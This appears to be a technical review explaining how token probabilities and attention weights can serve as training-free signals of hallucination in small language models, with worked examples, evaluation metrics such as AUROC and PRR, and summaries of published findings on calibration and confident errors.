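# Attention weights and generation probabilities as real-time signals of hallucination in small language models

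## Background: the two signals and how a detector is judged

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it repeatedly estimates which piece of text should come next and adds it until the answer is complete. Some answers are fluent but false, and researchers call these hallucinations. They are a particular problem in small language models, which can run on a laptop or a phone but store fewer facts than the large models in data centres.

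Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that computes generation probabilities and attention weights as it produces each piece of text. A generation probability is the probability the model assigns to that piece over the alternatives. Attention weights measure how heavily the model draws on each part of the earlier text. Both are available before the answer is finished, so researchers have tried to use them as an early warning of hallucination. For example, *Invoke Interfaces Only When Needed* (Zhao, Zhou and Qin, 2025) combines them in AttenHScore, a score for deciding when to pass a question from a small model to a larger one.

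### How a transformer writes an answer

In *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025), Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues asked Llama-3.1 8B, a model with eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), "What is King Henry holding in the Portrait of Henry VIII?" The correct answer is gloves and a dagger, but the model's answer mentioned a falcon.

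Software first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer revises every vector using information from the tokens before it. From the last vector that comes out of the top layer, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

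$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only three tokens have a non-negligible probability when the model names the object: "falcon" with a logit of 2, "sword" with 1 and "dagger" with 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by this total gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the model writes "falcon", the generation probability of that token is 0.67.

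The model adds the new token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one, so everything after "falcon" depends partly on "falcon". Some systems always take the most probable token. Others draw one at random according to the probabilities, so the same question may produce "falcon" on one run and "sword" on the next.

The softmax formula does not refer to the painting, so a probability of 0.67 means that "falcon" is a likely continuation given the patterns the model learned in training. That is at best indirect evidence about what Henry is holding. A correct answer can also have a low probability. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues point out in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) that token probabilities also reflect uncertainty about phrasing, and a model may split probability between two wordings of the same correct answer.

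Attention weights arise earlier in the same step, inside the layers. For each token a layer computes three vectors, known as the query, the key and the value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point, and a second softmax turns the results into shares:

$$M = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\mathrm{mask}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)\right)$$

$Q$ and $K$ hold the queries and keys of all the tokens, $d_k$ is the length of a key vector, and the mask stops each token from attending to later ones. Each row of $M$ holds one token's attention weights, which sum to 1. The layer uses these weights to average the value vectors, and the result feeds into the token's updated vector.

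Each layer runs this comparison several times in parallel, with different learned queries and keys each time, and each run is called an attention head. The attention weight between "falcon" and the word before it therefore has a separate value for every head in every layer, many hundreds in a model of this size. In the 29th layer of Llama-3.1 8B, Vazhentsev and colleagues found that most heads gave little weight to the preceding token anywhere in the answer. The 25th head gave it relatively high weight throughout, except at "falcon", where the weight dropped sharply. Anyone who builds a detector on attention has to choose which heads to use, whereas each generated token has only one generation probability.

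The attention weights that a token gives to earlier tokens are available as soon as the model processes that token. A score that uses the weights the token receives from later tokens lags behind the text, because the model must have generated those later tokens first.

### Wrong facts and wrong steps

From here on, hallucination means fluent output that is false or that the given text does not support. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) draws a corresponding distinction between factuality hallucination, which conflicts with real-world facts or has no basis in them, and faithfulness hallucination, which departs from the user's instructions, the supplied text, or what the model has just written. The falcon is a factuality error. If the prompt had included a catalogue entry listing gloves and a dagger, the same answer would also have been a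 faithfulness error.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces models' tendency to invent answers instead of admitting ignorance to two stages of development. In the first, a model learns the statistics of a large body of text, but some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern from which it could infer them. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect the resulting model to hallucinate on at least 20% of such facts. Later, developers tune models towards tests that give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score while admitting ignorance cannot. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model of about 600 billion parameters, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts.

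A model can also hallucinate by making a reasoning error, even when it has all the information it needs. Huang and colleagues give the example of a model solving 2x + 3 = 11. It correctly subtracts 3 to get 2x = 8, then divides by 2 and gets x = 3. They class this as a faithfulness hallucination because the conclusion contradicts the previous step.

A wrong fact often sits in a word or two, at a point where several alternatives compete, whereas after a wrong reasoning step the rest of the solution may follow quite smoothly. Vazhentsev and colleagues describe how a model can write a token with low confidence, condition on it, and then be highly confident in the errors that follow. Farquhar and colleagues exclude systematic reasoning failures from what their detector is meant to find. They target confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that they change with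 irrelevant details such as the random seed. A model that makes the same mistake every time may show no uncertainty for a detector to measure.

Zhao and colleagues say that AttenHScore amplifies "potential reasoning errors", but they test detection on four question-answering datasets in which most answers are short and factual. CoQA and SQuAD ask questions about a supplied passage, while TriviaQA and Natural Questions require the model to answer from memory in one or a few words. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that the method may not fully handle multi-hop reasoning, where an answer requires several linked inferences. Their results are therefore evidence about detecting factual errors, and separate evidence is needed to show that the method also detects errors in reasoning.

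### Why small models are the case of interest

There is no agreed size limit for a small language model. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) defines one as a model that fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough to serve one person. In 2025 that covered most models under 10 billion parameters. *Less Is More* (2026), which describes putting small models into a phone app, uses a typical limit of 3 billion, while *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) presents a 30-billion-parameter model for consumer hardware. Zhao and colleagues run their detection experiments on models with 7, 8 and 13 billion parameters. Because the term covers such different sizes, results for small models are hard to interpret without the parameter count.

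Small language models are attractive partly because they cost less to serve. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* puts the cost of serving a 7-billion-parameter model at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost for a model with 70 to 175 billion parameters. A model that runs locally also works offline and gives its user more control over private data.

Small models get more facts wrong than large ones. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. Across 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, model size and the amount of literature on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in reference quality. Qwen3-8B's average quality score was 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested models on requests for code that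 cannot exist. On theoretically impossible tasks, the hallucination rate was 0.84 for models with up to 7 billion parameters and 0.32 for those with 80 billion or more.

Increasing model size does not eliminate hallucination, though. In the same study, the largest models still fabricated on 85% of prompts involving plausible but nonexistent software packages. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built on nonexistent concepts, found that Qwen 3 models generally got better at abstaining as size increased to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion version hallucinated substantially more. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) likewise reports that accuracy rises with size while hallucination rates do not consistently fall. These findings are compatible if we separate how many facts a model has stored from how readily it guesses when it lacks one. A large model lacks a fact less often than a small one, but it may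 guess just as readily when it does.

This is the argument for a cascade, in which a small model answers first and a larger one is used only when needed. The savings depend on detecting when the larger model is needed. Zhao and colleagues note that some detectors use a large model to check each answer, which takes about as much computation as having the large model answer, or more. Signals that the small model has already computed look attractive by comparison.

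### Four families of detector

Training-free, single-generation scores apply a fixed formula to numbers the model produces while writing an answer. For the falcon answer, such a score might use the probability of "falcon", the drop in attention at that token, or both. AttenHScore and the method of Vazhentsev and colleagues belong to this family. These scores need no labelled examples or second answer, but they need access to the model's internal numbers.

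A detector can instead sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they disagree. Farquhar and colleagues generate ten answers and group those that mean the same thing, treating two answers as equivalent if each implies the other. They then compute the entropy of the groups, which measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. Ten rewordings of "he is holding a falcon" would give low entropy, while a mix of answers naming a falcon, a sword and a glove would give high entropy. The method requires ten generations for each question.

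Trained detectors are classifiers fitted on answers already labelled correct or incorrect. They can use the same signals as training-free scores. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) fits a classifier on attention sinks, which are tokens that draw a disproportionate share of attention. A classifier may learn the peculiarities of its training questions. Farquhar and colleagues observed this with a classifier that used the model's final internal vector and performed worse when the test questions came from a different dataset.

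The remaining family of methods checks the answer against an outside source. Smith and colleagues did this by looking up each reference in scholarly databases and comparing its title, authors, year and venue with the records. For Henry VIII, the source could be a museum catalogue. This check has an advantage over methods that rely on uncertainty because it can expose a falsehood that the model repeats with complete confidence. But it needs a source that covers the question, and time to consult it.

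### AUROC and PRR

Most detectors output a score, where higher means more suspect. The usual measure of a detector's quality is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector reaches 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

Suppose a detector gives these scores to six answers, the falcon among them:

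| Answer | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A (the falcon) | wrong | 0.9 |
| B | right | 0.7 |
| C | wrong | 0.6 |
| D | wrong | 0.4 |
| E | right | 0.3 |
| F | right | 0.1 |

Three wrong answers and three right ones make nine pairs. Answer A scores above all three right answers, which gives 3 correctly ordered pairs. C and D each score above E and F but below B, which adds 2 pairs each. The AUROC is therefore 7/9, or about 0.78. A tie would count as half a pair. Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for their method over 30 combinations of task and model, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which ignores meaning, and 0.687 for the trained classifier.

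Reversing the order of the scores changes the AUROC to 2/9, or 0.22. A score with an AUROC well below 0.5 still carries a signal, but it tends to rank right answers as more suspect than wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues tested perplexity, which is high when a model gave low probabilities to the tokens it wrote, on answers from the 7-billion-parameter model Vicuna. On SQuAD, under one of their two rules for labelling answers, its AUROC was 0.261, so the right answer had higher perplexity than the wrong one in about 74% of pairs.

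Flipping the sign of perplexity would give a score of 0.739 on SQuAD, but with the same model and labelling rule it would lower the TriviaQA score from 0.811 to 0.189, so flipping is useful only when one knows beforehand that the signal is reversed.

AUROC also doesn't account for how common errors are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a threshold catches 80% of the wrong answers but also flags 20% of the right ones. It flags 40 wrong answers and 190 right ones, so only about one flag in six is correct. With the same detection rates on a model that errs half the time, four flags in five would be correct.

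The prediction rejection ratio, or PRR, measures what a user gains by discarding suspect answers. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026), a study of software that converts sentences into graphs of their meaning, sets out the procedure. Sort the answers by score, remove the most suspect ones step by step, and record the average quality of those that remain. The area under the resulting curve is then compared with two others, one for random removal and one for an oracle that always removes the worst answer first:

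$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

For the six answers above, a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Keeping six, five, four, three, two and then one answer gives average qualities of 0.50, 0.60, 0.50, 0.67, 1 and 1. Their mean, which approximates the area, is 0.71. The mean is 0.81 for the oracle and 0.50 for random removal, so the PRR is about 0.68.

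Unlike AUROC, PRR accepts graded quality scores, so it suits summaries and translations that are only partly right. The two scales are easy to confuse because random guessing scores 0.5 in AUROC but 0 in PRR. A PRR of 0.5 means that the detector achieves half of the possible improvement over random removal, and a negative PRR means that it does worse than random removal.

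## Generation probabilities as evidence of error

A detector that uses generation probabilities has to reduce the model's distribution over possible next tokens to a single number. Several formulas do this, and they can differ on which of two distributions is more uncertain.

### From a distribution to a score

Let $p_t(v)$ be the probability that the model gives to token $v$ at step $t$, and let $y_t$ be the token it writes. The top-token probability $p_t^{(1)}$ is the largest value in the distribution, and the margin is its lead over the second largest, $p_t^{(2)}$. The negative log-probability, $-\log p_t(y_t)$, depends only on the probability of the token the model writes. It is 0 when that probability is 1 and rises as the probability falls. Entropy is the average negative log-probability of all the tokens the model could write, weighted by their probabilities. The perplexity of an answer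 of $T$ tokens is the exponential of their average negative log-probability.

Suppose that four tokens compete when the model names the object in Henry VIII's hand. A peaked distribution might give them probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, and a flat one 0.30, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.20. If the model writes the likeliest token and the answer ends there, the measures come out as follows:

| Measure | Formula | Peaked | Flat |
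|---|---|---|---|
| Top-token probability | $p_t^{(1)}$ | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Margin | $p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)}$ | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| Negative log-probability | $-\ln p_t(y_t)$ | 0.11 | 1.20 |
| Entropy | $-\sum_v p_t(v)\ln p_t(v)$ | 0.41 | 1.38 |
| Perplexity | $\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t(y_t)\right)$ | 1.11 | 3.33 |

In a longer answer, perplexity averages low-probability tokens with high-probability ones. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 give a perplexity of 1.60, which is closer to the peaked case than to the flat one. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) uses the inverse of perplexity, which is 0.62 in this example, as a confidence measure that adjusts for answer length.

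The formulas do not always agree. If random sampling picks the second token of the peaked distribution, the negative log-probability rises from 0.11 to 2.81, while the entropy, the margin and the top-token probability stay the same. The formulas can also rank distributions differently. For example, one distribution might split evenly between two tokens, while another gives 0.5 to one token and 0.01 to each of fifty others. The top-token probability is 0.5 in both. The margin is 0 for the even split and 0.49 for the other, so the even split is more uncertain by that measure. The second distribution is more uncertain by entropy, with 2.65 compared with 0.69 for the even split.

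No single formula works best in every case. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, compared four measures on competition mathematics and advanced science questions. In three of their five models, the gap between the highest and twentieth-highest logits predicted correctness better than entropy or top-token probability. In a fourth, Gemma 4-E4B, the choice of measure made little difference.

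### What a low probability can mean

When a model has not stored a fact, it tends to spread probability over several plausible answers. Detectors look for this spread, but it also occurs when several answers are correct. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, separated the two cases by writing three versions of each of 539 questions. The first version had a single correct answer, the second accepted any of several, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," and the third left out a detail needed to answer. They put the questions to five models, the smallest with 8 billion parameters, and used GPT-5 to judge the answers.

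A correct answer can have a low probability when the question has several correct answers. If a question has $N$ equally good answers and the model has stored them all, it may give each a probability of $1/N$. The answer it writes then has a negative log-probability of $\ln N$, which is 0.69 for two answers and 2.30 for ten. A model guessing evenly among ten wrong answers would also get 2.30. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence* (2025) attributes the effect to training, because several correct answers in the training data have to share a total probability of 1, so none of them can get close to 1.

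Goloburda and colleagues found that the scores detected errors much less well when questions had several right answers. Averaged over the five models, the PRR of mean token entropy fell from 0.593 on questions with one right answer to 0.405 on questions with several. The PRR of perplexity fell from 0.556 to 0.372, and that of the whole answer's probability (the product of its token probabilities) fell from 0.580 to 0.417. All the scores still did better than random removal, but their PRRs fell by between a quarter and a third.

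Uncertainty about phrasing, which Farquhar and colleagues pointed out, has a similar effect. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) adds that mean token entropy weights every position equally, so uncertainty between "Henry holds" and "In his hand is" raises it just as uncertainty about the object would. Zhou and colleagues found that punctuation, digits and mathematical symbols had higher average certainty than tokens made of ordinary words. An answer full of numbers can therefore look more certain than one in plain prose. They also found that when a word took several tokens, the later ones were more certain than the first, but leaving out the later ones didn't consistently improve the ranking.

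The opposite problem can occur when a question is missing information, because a model may still answer with high probability. For example, a model asked what "the king" is holding in "the portrait" could pick a king without asking which one was meant. Goloburda and colleagues found that models almost never asked for clarification, and that uncertainty scores were lower on answers to these questions than on ordinary wrong answers.

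A certainty score can have a high AUROC without separating right from wrong answers to the same question. Zhou and colleagues give a hypothetical example of two questions with ten answers each. Nine answers to the easy question are right, and all ten get a certainty of 1. Only one answer to the hard question is right, and all ten get 0. The AUROC over all twenty answers is 0.9, yet the score cannot rank the answers to either question. In their tests, for every model and measure, certainty was better at identifying questions the model was likely to get right than at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. This is a serious limitation for choosing among several drafts, but it matters less for a cascade, where the main task is to identify questions the small model will probably get wrong.

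### Calibration and instruction tuning

It is tempting to read a probability of 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right. This works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that among answers given with 90% confidence, 90% are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts $N$ answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

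$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$. Suppose 100 answers fall into two bins. The first has 60 answers with an average confidence of 0.9, and 75% of them are right. The second has 40 answers with an average confidence of 0.5, and 45% of them are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

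Good calibration does not guarantee a good detector. A model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 has an ECE of 0, but its AUROC is only 0.5 because all its answers tie. Conversely, halving every confidence of a well-calibrated model would worsen its calibration but leave its AUROC unchanged.

Base models, which have only learned to continue text, tend to be well calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation. Training penalises a model by the negative log-probability of the text that actually comes next. If a model put 70% of its probability on answers that were right only 60% of the time, it could reduce the penalty by moving some probability elsewhere. Extensive training should make such easy improvements, provided the model can anticipate what kind of answer it is about to give.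 The full argument is partly a conjecture, but the experiments support it. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 answers, grouped them by meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, including those with 1 billion parameters or fewer.

Most people use instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests and hold a conversation. Many of these were overconfident in the same tests. A comparison of three related 7-billion-parameter models suggests that one cause is preference training, which teaches a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. The version with this additional training was less well calibrated than the base model and a version tuned only to imitate example answers. Unlike preference training, imitation uses the same kind of penalty as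 the original training. Reasoning step by step also worsened calibration on mathematics, even in base models, presumably because a model cannot predict the answer before working it out.

Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by sampling, but token probabilities show the same damage. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and took confidence directly from the probabilities of A, B, C and D. They ran each model before tuning, after tuning, and after tuning with the chat format that normally surrounds a user's message. The ECEs for the smaller models were:

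| Model | Base | Tuned | Tuned, with chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

Tuning raised the expected calibration error by an average of 13.1 percentage points across all six models, and tuning plus the chat format raised it by 15.8. Accuracy improved at the same time. Gemma 3 4B went from 49% to 58% correct, but its probabilities matched its accuracy much less closely.

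A threshold chosen on a base model is unlikely to suit its tuned version. Users also cannot expect to find published calibration results for a new model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the reports for nine recent releases, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and none gave a calibration result.

An overconfident model's probabilities can still rank right answers above wrong ones, but this ranking can fail if both get probabilities near 1. Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, reports near-zero token entropy for both right and wrong answers in models of 0.36 to 1 billion parameters, though each test used only 20 to 50 questions.

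### Where in an answer the signal sits

In an early study, *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*, Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2024) tried to detect hallucinations from the first token of an answer. When they asked Falcon-40B which Scottish hero became guardian of Scotland in 1297, it answered Robert the Bruce instead of William Wallace, and its probability distribution over the first answer token was fairly flat. When it correctly placed the town of Sliema on Malta, the distribution had a sharp peak. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer, and trained classifiers on the model's internal signals at the first token. The best classifier reached an AUROC of about 0.8. Classifiers that used the probabilities did slightly worse than those that used attention, and averaging the signals over all the answer tokens did not meaningfully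 improve the results.

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, dropped the classifier. Their score uses the entropy $H$ of the 100 most likely tokens at the first position with actual content, after rescaling those probabilities to sum to 1:

$$\phi_{\text{first}} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln 100}$$

The score is 1 when one token has all the probability and 0 when all 100 tokens are equally likely. It would be 0.91 for the peaked distribution in the table of measures and 0.70 for the flat one.

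Gabriel and Wang tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and PopQA, two tests of factual recall. Another model, Qwen2.5-14B, judged the answers. The first-token score had an average AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for a method that generates ten more answers and checks how many agree in meaning with the original. The score did better on PopQA (0.875) than on TriviaQA (0.764). Its lead over the sampling method was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so the fair conclusion is that it matched sampling with about an eleventh of the compute used for generation. Gabriel and Wang did not compare it with the probability of the whole answer, so their results do not show that the first token is better than all the tokens together.

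The most direct evidence about token position comes from *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025). Snel and Oh used RAGTruth, a collection of model responses with labels marking passages that contradict the supplied material or have no basis in it. They recomputed the logits at every token for responses from Mistral 7B and from Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They then numbered the tokens in each false passage and measured how well various scores separated the tokens at each position from tokens outside the false passages. Each model had between 1,395 and 1,953 false passages.

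At the first false token, entropy and perplexity reached AUROCs close to 0.8 in all four models. At later tokens, every AUROC was only slightly above 0.5. The median false passage was six to eight tokens long, so the scores barely distinguished most false tokens from correct ones. Results at the first token also varied widely between responses.

This fits the pattern that Vazhentsev and colleagues described, in which a model's token probabilities rise once it has conditioned on its own error. In the Scottish example, a model may assign a low probability to "Robert", but after "Robert the" it assigns a high probability to "Bruce".

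Part of the contrast may come from the position of tokens within words. Zhou and colleagues found that tokens at the start of a word are less certain than those that complete it, whether or not the word is correct. A false passage will usually begin at the start of a word, while the correct tokens in Snel and Oh's comparison include many word endings. Comparing only tokens that start words would show how much of the 0.8 comes from the error itself.

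The first token may also be less useful when the answer is a sentence. In "The portrait shows Henry with a falcon", the uncertainty may not appear until the last word. Gabriel and Wang limit their claims to short factual answers. In the long solutions studied by Zhou and colleagues, the opening tokens contained information about the question's difficulty, while the weaker evidence about whether a particular solution was right came nearer the end. When the position of the critical token is unknown, a detector can use the highest entropy anywhere in the answer, which is one of the baseline scores in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026).

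### Confident errors

The main objection to all these scores is that models assign high probabilities to some wrong answers. A model may have learned a popular misconception, or settled on one reading of an ambiguous question. Even perfect calibration would not prevent this, since 5% of the answers given with 95% confidence would still be wrong.

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors on questions a model could answer. They selected questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions that the model consistently got right. Then they asked again with a different introduction, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and collected the answers that no longer matched the reference. They measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, the margin, and the spread of meanings across several sampled answers. For each measure,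 they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

Between 10% and 40% of the errors were still made with high confidence. Instruction tuning also made this problem worse. In one test, about 20% of errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base version of Mistral 7B and at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version.

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with a wider set of everyday prompts, put the share at 9% to 43%, depending on the model, dataset and measure. For the base version of Mistral 7B, sampling several answers cut the share on Natural Questions to 20%, from about 40% with first-token probability. Sampling did not help with the tuned version, where the share was 31% with sampling and 29% without.

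These figures cover only errors that a change of prompt produced on questions the model could otherwise answer. They exclude cases where the model has learned something false, and those errors may be confident too. The overall share of hallucinations that are confident in ordinary use could therefore be higher or lower.

Probability scores are still useful despite confident errors. An AUROC of 0.82 already reflects such errors, since it means that, ignoring ties, the wrong answer looks safer than the right one in 18% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer. A user can demand more certainty before accepting an answer, but many correct answers have low certainty, so a stricter threshold sends more of them for unnecessary checking. Gabriel and Wang accept that their score will not reliably catch confident falsehoods and recommend combining it with retrieval or human review where such errors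 would be dangerous.

A better formula cannot solve the problem completely. If a right answer and a wrong one have the same probability distributions at every step, entropy, margin and every other function of those distributions will give them the same score. Telling them apart requires information from outside the model or from its internal layers. *HACK* contains some evidence that the internal layers can help. A classifier trained on internal vectors specifically to catch confident errors outperformed existing methods on those cases, although only by 1% to 5%. In a separate experiment, shifting the models' internal vectors towards those typical of correct answers corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on TriviaQA questions the models could otherwise answer, compared with 5% to 7% of the errors on questions they consistently got wrong.

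## Attention weights as evidence of error

Attention weights come from the model's internal layers, so they might expose an error that generation probabilities miss. To use them, a detector has to reduce many weights to one number. Llama-3.1 8B, for example, has 1,024 attention heads, each with its own table of weights for every answer.

### The measures and their formulas

The table below gives invented weights for one head and a text of five tokens. The prompt is a start marker (a special token that opens the text) followed by "King" and "holds", and the model answers "a falcon". Each row shows how one token divides its attention between itself and the tokens before it.

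| Token | Start | King | holds | a | falcon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | | | | |
| King | 0.7 | 0.3 | | | |
| holds | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | | |
| a | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | |
| falcon | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Let $a_{i,j}$ be the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$. The simplest measure is attention to the previous token, $a_{i,i-1}$, which is 0.2 for "a" and 0.1 for "falcon". Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest that this weight reflects how naturally a token follows from its immediate context. They argue that when a model hallucinates, it relies more on general patterns in what tends to come next and attends less to the previous token.

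A second measure runs down a column and averages the attention that a token receives from itself and from every later token. With $T$ tokens in the text, this average is the sink score:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{T-i+1}\sum_{u=i}^{T} a_{u,i}$$

The start marker has a sink score of 0.68, while the other four tokens have scores between 0.10 and 0.18.

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, compare attention to the prompt with attention to the answer so far. Their lookback ratio at step $t$ is

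$$\mathrm{LR}_t = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{prompt}}}{\bar{a}_{\text{prompt}} + \bar{a}_{\text{answer}}}$$

where each $\bar{a}$ is an average weight per token. In the row for "a", the three prompt tokens average 0.27 and the single answer token has 0.2, so the ratio is 0.57. The prompt takes 80% of the weight in total, but averaging allows for its greater length. The reasoning behind the ratio is that a model summarising an article is more likely to go wrong when it draws on its own previous words instead of the article. This applies only when the prompt contains the correct facts, so it offers no reason to expect a signal when a model answers from memory. The ratio also has a separate value for every head, and Chuang and colleagues train a classifier to combine them.

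Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Check*, use the diagonal of the table, which holds each token's attention to itself. For one head and $m$ tokens of prompt and answer, they compute

$$\frac{1}{m}\ln\det A = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ln a_{j,j}$$

and then combine the heads in a layer. The equality holds because every entry above the diagonal is zero, which makes the determinant the product of the diagonal entries. Those entries are also the matrix's eigenvalues, numbers that summarise how a matrix transforms its input. The score for the example is −1.35. It is very cheap to compute, but the derivation doesn't explain why low self-attention should accompany false statements.

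Finally, attention entropy measures how widely a token spreads its attention:

$$H_i = -\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\ln a_{i,j}$$

Attention entropy is 0 when all the weight falls on one token and reaches its maximum, $\ln i$, when the weights are equal. *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (More and Pawar, 2026) found that, in a classifier for arithmetic errors, a high maximum entropy predicted failure while a high mean entropy predicted success. The result for mean entropy is surprising because one might expect a model that lacks the relevant information to scatter its attention.

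Anyone applying these formulas has to decide which row belongs to which token. *LEMON* (2026) explains that a model produces each response token from the query at the preceding position. The row for "a" therefore contributed to the choice of "falcon", and the model computed the row for "falcon" one step later, when it processed that word. Chuang and colleagues point out that all candidate tokens share the same attention pattern at a given step. If random sampling had picked "dagger" instead, the row for "a" would have been the same, and only the next row could differ between the right word and the wrong one.

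The literature is inconsistent about which token labels a row of attention weights. Vazhentsev and colleagues define their weight as running from a token to its predecessor, which under the usual labelling means the model computes it after the token has been generated. Yet they describe the diagonal entries in LLM-Check as attention to the previous token, which is true only if each row is labelled with the token it helps to produce. Someone who reimplements these scores under the wrong convention will measure a different quantity.

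### Heads that respond to a false token

The drop in attention at "falcon" comes from one of the 32 heads in one layer, for one answer to a question from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Vazhentsev and colleagues show similar examples from Gemma-2 9B, and from Llama-3.1 8B on summaries and translations. These examples show that the pattern can occur, but not how often. The falcon example also lacks a comparison with the same head's weight when the model writes "dagger" in the same position, so some of the drop could come from starting a new content word.

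The researchers then compared whole answers from Llama-3.1 8B. They ranked its TruthfulQA answers by AlignScore, an automatic measure of agreement in meaning with a reference answer, and took the ten best and the ten worst. For every head in the 23rd and 29th layers, they averaged the attention to the preceding token over each answer. Certain heads consistently had higher averages in the correct answers. The sample is small, and differences are easier to detect in it than in ordinary use, where most answers fall between these extremes.

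A broader comparison used answers with an AlignScore above 0.9 or below 0.1. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, but the paper does not say how many answers fell in each group. The head with the highest average attention to the preceding token showed a clear difference between right and wrong answers. The difference largely disappeared when the researchers averaged over all the heads in the layer. Most heads give the preceding token little weight whether or not the answer is right, so averaging obscures the difference in the few heads that show one.

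In the same groups, the effect fades quickly with distance. Vazhentsev and colleagues measured attention to each of the six preceding tokens. Attention differed substantially between right and wrong answers only for the nearest two tokens, and the difference was much larger for the nearest one.

They call the responsive heads "uncertainty-aware" and choose one in each layer $l$ without using any labels. For an answer of $N$ tokens, the rule is

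$$h_l = \arg\max_{h}\; \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=2}^{N} a^{l,h}_{i,i-1}$$

The rule selects the head that attends most to preceding tokens, on the assumption that this head's attention to them can drop the most. It does not check whether the head's weights separate true statements from false ones.

The choice of head is fairly stable between datasets. Vazhentsev and colleagues looked at 13 middle layers of Llama-3.1 8B on a translation dataset and on CoQA. In 11 of the layers, the rule chose the same head most often on both datasets. On CoQA, however, the most frequent choice accounted for 27% to 100% of answers, depending on the layer.

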